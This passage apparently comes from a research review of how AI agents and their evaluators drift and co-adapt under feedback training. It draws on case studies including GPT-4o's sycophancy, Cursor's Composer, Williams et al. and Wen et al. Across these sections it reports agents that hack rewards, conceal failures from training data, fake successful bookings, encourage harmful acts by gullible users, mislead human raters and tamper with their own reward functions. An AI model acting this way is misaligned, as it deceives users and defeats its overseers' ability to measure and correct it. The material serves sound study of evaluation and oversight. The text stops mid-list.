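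The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards, and it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy.

An invented example shows how an additional reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The flattering answer takes the lead once ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the scores from each evaluator stay the same.

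OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. The small group that received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

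The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users' ratings favour flattery in training, they will probably favour it in the test too. The expert testers offered a more independent check, but the company gave their doubts less weight.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B test results looked good.

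OpenAI repaired the agent by rolling back the update, but its account does not cover what happened to the ratings that users gave the sycophantic version, and it does not report a second round in which those ratings trained another model. The account describes something closer to reward hacking, in which the update gave more influence to some users' existing preference for agreement.

### Live users as a source of reward

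OpenAI did not report comparing versions that differed only in their use of ratings, but Meta ran such a test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a response, which happened for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight of this reward, and randomly assigned live users to them.

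| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages in the training data containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

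The controlled comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the change. The 28% increase is much better supported than the 9.7% increase, which was barely statistically significant. The significance calculation also treated every prompt as independent, although one user could send many. The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses.

The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. That check could not show how an agent would behave once training rewarded it for a high score. The experiment also covered only one round. A second round would have collected hearts from conversations in which farewells were up to four times as common.

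The code-editor company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

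In Cursor's case, the agent's behaviour did contaminate the data available to its evaluator. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 60 easy tasks and 30% of 40 hard ones, for 66 successes out of 100. If it instead breaks its tool call on every hard task, those tasks drop out of the record, which then shows 54 successes out of 60. The measured success rate rises from 66% to 90%, although the agent solves 12 fewer tasks. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

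Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad edits but not code that the agent never wrote. The company noticed falling edit rates and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That protection depends on the failures reaching the training data, and the broken tool calls kept them out.

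### What a company's own account can establish

Company accounts are most useful for facts that only insiders can observe, such as which rewards a company used, what its tests measured and when it acted. They give weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o failure an "early assessment", and it did not report testing a version that left out only the thumbs reward and kept every other change. The operators of the web service that ran for 61 cycles had a similar problem isolating the cause after they changed the criterion and the evaluator together.

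Evidence on whether fixes work is often incomplete too. OpenAI showed that goblin mentions dropped after it retired Nerdy, which removed the instructions that encouraged them. It did not report results from a model trained entirely after it removed the reward and filtered the data, so the post doesn't show how well those two measures worked.

A few published cases also cannot show how common such faults are, because companies choose which ones to describe and some are much easier to notice than others. Staff could search for "goblin" once they suspected a problem, but they could not search for a single word to find out whether a chatbot had become slightly more willing to agree with its users.

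### How much sycophancy comes from human preferences

Two later studies give reason to doubt that people's ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

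This is good evidence that preference training added little sycophancy to these models. Human preferences could still have had an indirect influence, because SFT data can include answers from older models that were trained on them. OpenAI says it uses answers from existing models in SFT. The study also did not test repeated training on live ratings, so it can't show what happened to GPT-4o.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the ratings themselves. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from paid workers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the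 user was right. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

The average hides a large difference between the datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's volunteers, who choose the answer they like, may resemble a product's users more closely than Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited to represent diverse values. The Chatbot Arena result therefore makes OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs ratings plausible, even though people do not prefer agreement in every setting.

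Sycophancy can also rise without any training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Removing user ratings from training would not remove this effect.

### Training on simulated users who can be influenced

Two experiments from 2024 tested what training for approval can do when researchers control the rewards. Both used models that are now old and small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had received safety training. In each round, the agent talked to users simulated by another language model, which also gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Training made approved responses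 more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round used the updated agent.

There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total:

- In therapy conversations, the agent learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
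- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues then limited such users, whom they called *gameable*, to a small share of the therapy conversations. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed those hints.

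Even a small group of gameable users can give an agent an incentive to produce harmful responses if the agent can recognise them. Suppose a harmful response gains 1 point of reward with a gameable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If the agent has to treat everyone alike, harmful responses increase its average reward only when more than half of the users are gameable. If it can tell the groups apart, it can increase its reward by giving harmful responses only to gameable users, however few there are. A smaller share of gameable users gives the agent fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change the incentive.

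The safeguards worked unevenly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Filtering out harmful conversations with GPT-4o-mini before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, but the agent then discouraged users from booking in subtler ways. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained agents often scored nearly the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

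Williams and colleagues found similar harm with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all their users were simulated. The researchers' prompts determined what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are in real life.

### Human raters who miss more errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their agents were two 7-billion-parameter language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained one version of the question-answering model against a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another version against a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

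For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs on 250 questions per task, without telling them whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. Readers had three minutes and programmers ten, and both groups earned bonuses for correct judgements. The researchers checked these judgements against labels from readers with no time limit and, for programs, an average of 34 tests per problem.

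| Task and reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column uses only questions the agent got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from a change in which questions it failed.

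The agents had become better at defending wrong answers. On the passages, they argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the agents became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Lack of effort does not explain the errors. The readers used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The time limit probably mattered, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The results therefore apply best to hurried ratings, which are common in products, and don't show that the same arguments would mislead an expert who had several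 hours to check them.

### Fooled raters and changed raters

A *fooled* rater makes a mistake about a particular answer, though her standard is the same as before. Suppose the telephone company's chatbot tells a customer that it has reset her line when it has not, and she gives it a thumbs-up. If she learns that the line is still dead, she will want to withdraw the rating. A *changed* rater applies a different standard. For example, months of flattery might lead the customer to mark down plain replies that she would once have praised. Nobody has misled her about those replies, so showing her the network log will not alter her rating.

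Raters who were fooled and raters whose views have changed can both introduce errors into a refitted reward model, but these errors need different repairs. More time, better tools or a delayed survey can help a fooled rater. A rater whose views have changed will sincerely give the same answer when asked again, as Bob the conspiracy theorist did.

Wen and colleagues present evidence that raters were fooled. The same people judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the post-RLHF outputs. A lasting change in their standards would have affected their judgments of both sets. Williams and colleagues' booking agent also fooled its users, who could not see that the tool had failed.

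One of Williams and colleagues' settings did include a change in the user. If the agent persuaded an undecided simulated user to try something harmful, the user had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wrote this reaction into the simulation and describe the set-up as unrealistic. It shows that an agent can learn to exploit such a change if it occurs. Wei and colleagues' models of co-evolving preferences similarly assume a shift in taste and derive lock-in from it.

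The closest evidence from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one group of about 50 cases, users appeared to adopt conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the chatbot had validated. Some ended relationships or confronted people as a result, and most kept their beliefs rather than expressing regret.

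In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The share of such conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop in which the chatbot changes its raters might produce this increase, but Sharma and colleagues note that different people may have started giving feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more. The high ratings could also come from people who were fooled, or who had always wanted a chatbot to take their side.

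Experiments cited by Yang and colleagues found that sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and encouraged dependence. These effects could change how people later rate answers, but a stronger political opinion does not by itself show that someone now rates answers differently. To show that, a study would need to have the same people score the same answers before and after long use of a chatbot and compare them with a control group, which none of these studies did.

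## Studies that separate change in the agent from change in the evaluator

When an agent and its evaluator both change, a higher score can mean that the agent improved, that the evaluator became more lenient, or that the evaluator came to favour this agent's habits. Scores over time look the same in all three cases. Gong and colleagues argue that developers have to track changes to the evaluator as part of the system, along with changes to the agent. The basic remedy is to save old versions of both and score each version of the agent with each version of the evaluator.

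### Scoring every agent with every evaluator

Take again the telephone company whose chatbot scored 70 in March and 80 in June, with a new judge in between. Suppose the company had also updated the chatbot, and now has each judge score both agents on the same questions:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 77 |
| New agent | 72 | 80 |

The 10-point rise splits into three parts:

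$$80 - 70 = \underbrace{(72-70)}_{2} + \underbrace{(77-70)}_{7} + \underbrace{(80-77)-(72-70)}_{1}$$

The score rose by 10 points from the old agent under the old judge to the new agent under the new judge. The agent improved by 2 points by the old judge's standard. The new judge scores the old agent's unchanged answers 7 points higher than the old judge does, so those 7 points come from leniency. The remaining point is extra favour towards the new agent, because the new judge puts the two agents 3 points apart instead of 2.

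Contamination would produce an extra point like this if the new judge had learned from the new agent's answers to reward that agent's habits. A new judge that was better at recognising a real improvement would also produce it, and so would a change of scale. For example, a judge that multiplied every old score by 1.5 and subtracted 28 would give exactly the numbers in the table, whichever agent had written the answers.

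The extra point could also be due to chance. If each of the four averages had an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the extra favour would be 2 points, twice the size of the effect. The error is smaller if both judges score the same answers, because an unusually good or bad answer affects both scores.

A third judge would give a better test of contamination. The company would fit it like the new judge, with the same number of comparisons, but leave out the new agent's answers. If this judge scored the agents at 77 and 79, exposure to the new agent's answers would probably explain the extra point. The company could then check the network logs to see whether the answers that scored higher because of the exposure had solved more customers' problems.

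Ground truth is also needed to interpret the other parts. If the company trained the new agent against the old judge, the 2-point gain may come from reward hacking.

This design needs the old judge's weights, prompt and settings. Saved answers are enough to rescore the old agent, but getting its answers to new questions requires its saved weights. A company that rents its judge may be unable to score either set of answers with the old judge, because a provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model. This is one reason Liu's conflicting GPT-4o results are hard to interpret.

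### Reviewers who differ in strictness

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used overlap in reviewers' work to separate an agent's performance from its reviewers' strictness. Companies can arrange such overlap, whereas they can't save a human reviewer's earlier standards for later use. The agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews, in 14 roughly fortnightly batches, on nine areas such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. The main index is the average of the nine scores, measured in standard deviations (SD).

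Reviewer A scored every batch alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and A scored the rest, except for part of one batch that a third reviewer scored. On the batches they shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The date of the batch explained only 1.4% of the variation between scores, while date and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

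Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

$$y = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon$$

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's performance in batch *t*, γ<sub>*r*</sub> is reviewer *r*'s leniency, and ε covers noise and the peculiarities of one interview. Within a batch, all reviewers score the same agent, so the difference between two reviewers' average scores gives the difference in their leniency.

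Suppose A's scores average 80 in May. In June, A averages 84 on her half of the interviews and B averages 72 on his. The overall June average is 78, so the agent appears to have got 2 points worse. But B is 12 points stricter, so on A's scale both halves average 84, and the agent has improved by 4 points.

Something similar happened with Zara. The unadjusted index was almost flat, rising by 0.002 SD a month, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102. From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's adjusted performance improved by 0.48 SD, but the change in reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, leaving a visible rise of 0.13 (figures are rounded). Scores from A alone need no adjustment for strictness, and they rose by 0.124 SD a month.

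Zhang and Esposito estimated the reviewers' differences separately for each area because a single correction for strictness would not have been enough. B scored delays 1.40 SD lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 SD lower, and he reported critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with her 5.0%. They also found that critical failures rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. The steadily improving index did not show this rise.

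The method assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. The gap between A and B varied between 0.53 and 0.90 SD across the nine batches they shared, so this was only approximately true. It would be a more serious problem if both reviewers became more lenient together, because the agent would seem to improve while the gap between them stayed the same. Zhang and Esposito assume this did not happen. The firm could test the assumption by mixing some undated recordings from March into a current batch.

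Support tickets provide a partial check from outside the review process. Between May and mid-September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the direction of the adjusted trend, although the candidates also changed over the summer and may have differed in how likely they were to complain.

The study shows evaluation drift, and its data contain no evidence that the agent changed its reviewers. The same statistical method applies to LLM judges, and Zhang and Esposito recommend overlapping judge versions too because "a judge version is a rater". In the telephone company's example, overlap would reveal the new judge's 7 points of leniency. But a model with one fixed leniency per judge has no term for extra favour towards one agent, so an analyst looking for contamination would have to add that term.

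### Changes that no release recorded

A company also has to know when its agent changed. During the study, the firm behind Zara made three production releases that could have affected the agent's behaviour. Yet the largest shift in the adjusted index, a rise of 0.34 SD, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent release.

Zhang and Esposito offer several possible explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted.

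They also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without a new evaluation or release, uncertainty about the agent's performance would be as large as the biggest change they had measured around a release. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks, and it assumes gradual change, although most of the change came in a few steps.

In the rescoring design, a version number therefore does not reliably identify the old agent. A developer who saves dated answers can at least rescore what the agent produced.

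### When search systems contain their own judge

Even an unchanged judge can become less reliable if the systems it scores start to use it as a component. This concern comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers now often use LLM judges instead of the traditional human assessors to decide which documents are relevant to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dispute. Studies often find that LLM judges agree with people, and some researchers have concluded that human assessors may no longer be necessary.

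In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a short paper for a 2026 workshop, Laura Dietz argues that this agreement holds only for systems like those in the original comparison. She describes a process of co-adaptation:

1. Researchers compare an LLM judge with human assessors on existing systems, which mostly do not contain such a judge, and find that it agrees with them.
2. Developers build the same kind of judge into their systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data.
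3. The judge then grades systems that share its preferences, so a score partly measures how closely a system follows the judge.
4. Companies and researchers adopt the systems with the highest scores, which may be inferior to others.

The improvements in the second step can be real. Dietz cites an experiment with submissions to TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. Reordering several systems' results with an LLM judge called UMBRELA improved their rankings as measured by human assessors.

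A system can improve and still be ranked too high. Suppose a search system scores 70 with both an LLM judge and human assessors. Its developer adds the judge as a component, which raises its score to 80 with the judge and 74 with the humans. A rival system scores 76 with both. The first system has improved by 4 points according to the humans, but a leaderboard based on the judge's scores wrongly places it above its rival.

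In the terms used so far, this is reward hacking across a whole field. It would lead to contamination if someone trained a new judge on those systems' outputs. Comparing old and new LLM judges might not reveal the problem, since both could share the preferences the systems have copied, so the developer would also need scores from human assessors.

The evidence for the rest of the process is uneven. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report that both evaluation frameworks and the systems they grade now use methods based on "nuggets", short pieces of information that a good answer should contain, which supports the claim about adoption. For the third step, Dietz cites several studies in which judges became unreliable when they graded related systems. Her own paper contains no new experiment and no example of a company that chose an inferior system for this reason.

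Dietz also predicts that judges will become worse at distinguishing between the best systems. A judge can only reward qualities it can recognise, so once several systems satisfy everything it checks, they get similar scores even if people could still tell them apart. She proposes testing this on systems improved with LLM judges but reports no results.

Her most disputable claim is that ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts cannot solve the problem, because developers can build the same safeguards into their systems. Zhou's experiments partly support this, since an agent trained against a panel of judges also learned to convince a judge outside the panel. But developers can know that an evaluator uses hidden labels without knowing what those labels are.

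Dietz recommends comparing the judge with fresh human judgements of current systems in every evaluation cycle, arguing that developers cannot build human judgement into a system as they can the judge. Fresh judgements would show whether the judge's scores had drifted from those of human assessors. They would be less useful if the systems had also learned what persuades people, as Wen and colleagues' agents did.

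### The evidence behind claims of self-improvement

Chen and colleagues, whose audit questioned the Red Queen prover's lead, measured how often researchers keep an evaluation outside the loop. They searched a preprint server for papers up to October 2026 whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 they found, 114 reported an experiment on a working system that proposed and kept changes to improve itself or another AI system. The main results cover the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving.

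An independent check requires tasks that were not used to choose changes, and a grader that does not share the development evaluator's errors. Of the 90 studies, 81 reported some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) clearly used tasks that had not influenced selection. Some of the others used the final test to choose which version to report.

Even 60% may be too high. A human coder independently classified a random sample of the studies, and when the coder and the AI assistant disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In this checked sample, only 10 of the 22 studies that called themselves recursively self-improving (45%) used fully separate tasks. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%.

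Independent graders were easiest to find for tasks with checkable answers. Of 65 studies of such tasks, 57 used a program, a simulated environment or reference answers for their final evaluation. Another 25 studies included open-ended work. Of these, one used only human raters, four used a model from another family, 15 used a mixture of graders, and five reported no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

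Only 10 of the 90 studies reported both development scores and independent scores for the same rounds, so readers of the other 80 cannot tell whether the two diverged. Some of the available comparisons showed large gaps. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites coding agents, raised accuracy by 42.4 points (from 50.8% to 93.2%) on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate sets of tasks.

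In another study, a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests over 123 rounds, yet the robot never completed its target task. The evaluator counted an object as reached if the robot came within a certain distance of it, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance, which is reward hacking rather than contamination.

### Errors that two graders share

A final grader may fail to expose the development judge's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the final result overstates the true gain by λ*b*, where *b* is the development judge's added bias and λ is the fraction of that bias the final grader shares. The two graders' scores alone are not enough to calculate either *b* or λ.

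Suppose the telephone company's development judge shows a 10-point gain, its final grader shows 7, and the network logs show a true gain of 4. The development judge's error is then 6 points and the final grader's is 3, so λ is 0.5. The gap between the two graders is only 3 points, half the development judge's error, because the final grader shares some of the bias. If it had shared all of the bias, both would have shown a 10-point gain and there would have been no gap.

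Measuring the shared error therefore requires a comparison with ground truth. Chen and colleagues suggest using a program that checks the result, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Zhou's hidden exact-match check showed that choosing a grader from another company may not be enough. The formula assumes that all the scores are on the same scale and that the final grader's bias is proportional to the development judge's, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it in a real product.

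Chen and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's agreement with ground truth on outputs produced after optimisation, because anchor data lose value as an agent changes. Dietz makes the same point about search systems.

### Stress tests

Running several versions of an agent and judge can be expensive, so developers may look for cheaper warning signs. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) propose making small, controlled changes to an agent's output and seeing how the score changes. They also check that changes meant to preserve the content do preserve it. If the telephone company removed the headings and bullet points from a reply without altering its advice, a large drop in the score would suggest that the agent had been earning points for formatting.

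The open-source toolkit *Judge Reliability Harness* checks that a judge's score stays stable when an edit preserves an answer's meaning, and also that it changes when an edit alters the meaning. A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass the first test but fail the second.

Akter and colleagues report the test's *precision*, the share of flagged cases in which the agent was exploiting the evaluator, and its *recall*, the share of exploitation cases that it flagged.

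| Setting | Cases labelled by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in games, simulated robots and other environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

For language models, the test therefore missed about one exploit in five, and about a quarter of its warnings were false. Akter and colleagues also report that warning signs appeared before quality declined.

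Precision would be lower in a product where exploits are rare. The abstract does not give the share of exploits among the 1,200 cases, but if it was half, the reported figures imply that the test wrongly flags about 27% of honest outputs. At that rate, if only 50 of 1,000 outputs were exploits, the test would catch about 39 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, for a precision of 13%.

The reinforcement-learning figures also warrant caution. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports exactly the same precision and recall for six detectors. Two of them compare the agent's reward with a measure of its true objective. Chatbot developers often lack such a measure, and those who have one can directly see a growing gap between it and the reward.

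### What a drift alarm can miss

An alarm that monitors only the average score can miss two changes that cancel out. If the telephone company's chatbot gets 5 points worse while its judge becomes 5 points more lenient, the score stays the same. An alarm that compares each month with the previous one can also miss slow drift. With a threshold of 3 points, it would not go off if the judge became 1 point more lenient every month for a year.

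Rescoring a fixed set of old answers detects both changes in the judge, but it can still miss contamination because the old answers may not contain the habit that the judge has learned to reward. In the example at the start of this section, rescoring the old agent's answers reveals the 7 points of general leniency but not the extra point for the new agent.

Stress tests can find an agent's habit only if someone thinks to vary it. For example, removing bullet points would not expose a chatbot that falsely claims to have reset a customer's line. Shihab and colleagues also warn that agents may adapt to detectors, which seems most likely if the developer includes the detector's alarm in the reward.

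Zara's test version is a real example of a fault outside the measured categories. Over several weeks, reviewers' average score on the form's single question about overall quality fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index of nine technical scores barely moved. One reviewer scored almost all of these recordings, so a change of reviewer does not explain the drop. An alarm based on the index would probably not have gone off.

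Scores also do not show how an agent obtained them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating, then had people check the cases that appeared to have succeeded. The reviewers confirmed that some agents had passed by finding solutions they were not supposed to see, or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Such passes appeared relatively rare on most benchmarks, although CAISI cautions that its search may have missed some.

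## Attempts to repair the agent or the evaluator afterwards

By the time a developer finds a fault in an evaluator, the agent has usually learned from its scores, and later data or models may have inherited the result. Suppose the telephone company discovers that its chatbot writes long answers for no good reason. It could try five repairs:

| Repair | What the company does | Where the preference for length can remain |
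|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | Replaces a 300-word reply with one line | Both models' weights, stored comparisons, shared memory |
| Change the agent's instructions | Adds "answer in under 80 words" to the prompt | Both models' weights, stored comparisons, shared memory |
| Retrain the agent | Fine-tunes the chatbot on short answers | The evaluator's weights, stored comparisons, shared memory |
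| Repair the evaluator | Trains the reward model to ignore length | The agent's weights, stored comparisons, shared memory |
| Clean the stored data | Relabels old comparisons and deletes long example replies | Both models' weights |

Any store that a repair misses can bring the error back, just as the estimate in the one-dimensional example climbed back to 2 after an auditor reset it.

### Changing the instructions

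New instructions are easy to add and take effect immediately, but they don't change the model's weights. For example, an instruction suppressed GPT-5.5's inherited goblin habit but left the weights unchanged.

In Roesner and Kohno's experiment with Hyperagents, a system that writes its own instructions, the system kept an instruction to skip a security check even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Versions with and without the instruction probably scored similarly on that benchmark, so the search did not select against it. Pu and colleagues report that, in a single run, the instruction disappeared when the system continued on a benchmark that explicitly penalised the vulnerability. Removing the source of an error may therefore not be enough unless something also penalises the error, which requires somebody to have identified it.

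### Training the agent out of an exploit

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran an early test of retraining in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), using language models that are now old. They trained the models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the evaluation, beginning with flattery. The resulting models occasionally rewrote their own reward function, although no task had trained them to. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

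In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), models that learned to exploit the company's coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in tests that resembled chats, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. Testing only in conversation would therefore have missed the remaining misbehaviour. More varied safety training worked better.

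Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that misconduct arising from reward hacking can survive later safety training. A faulty evaluator can therefore affect behaviour it never scored. A developer who corrects its scores on coding tasks does not directly change what the agent has learned to do elsewhere.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct in a simple open-source training environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Training in environments that resist the exploit reduced the spread. So did *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt describes the exploit as acceptable in that environment, so that using it does not teach the model to misbehave more generally. Both measures apply during training, so the results do not show that either can repair a model that has already learned to misbehave.

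As a third measure, the researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, to implant a belief that was supposed to stop the misconduct from spreading. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made its behaviour worse. A repair can evidently pass a test at first and still fail once training resumes. Fine-tuning on the documents had also increased misconduct before reinforcement learning began, mainly in a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. In a control experiment, the same technique did influence later training when it taught the model a new association instead of overriding an existing one.

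### Reconstructing the reward that an agent learned

To retrain an agent, a developer needs to know which behaviour to discourage. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to identify that behaviour by comparing the agent's answers with those of the model before RLHF.

The telephone company's chatbot shows why this is possible. Training raised the share of long answers from 50% to 88%, which multiplied their odds by about 7.4. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, and multiplying that by the RLHF penalty of 0.1 gives 0.2, the extra points the reward model gave long answers. An auditor could therefore recover the error from the chatbot's behaviour without seeing the reward model.

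Real answers vary too much for an auditor to count them like this. IR3 instead trains a separate network to give each answer a score *R*. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained agent and four from the earlier model, and it has to identify the trained agent's answer. The probability it assigns to answer *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(j)}}$$

If the network scores the trained agent's answer at 2 and the other four at 0, it gives the trained agent's answer a probability of 65%. To do well, the network has to give high scores to whatever RLHF made more common. Beigi and colleagues prove that this method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

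The next step uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down another network's internal activity into a small number of active features, to split each score into a sum of contributions from those features. Beigi and colleagues then examine answers they know exploited the reward. They count a feature as exploited if it raises the scores of these answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model biased towards length, they found 22 such features, which represented verbosity, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding.

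The score is now the sum of a clean part and an exploited part. Suppose a long answer earns 2 clean points and 1 exploited point, while a short one earns 1.9 clean points and none for the exploit. The long answer originally leads by 3 points to 1.9. IR3 offers four ways to retrain the agent:

- *Clean reward* drops the exploited part, so the long answer still leads, by 2 points to 1.9.
- *Adversarial shaping* subtracts the exploited part from the clean part, so the short answer leads by 1.9 points to 1.
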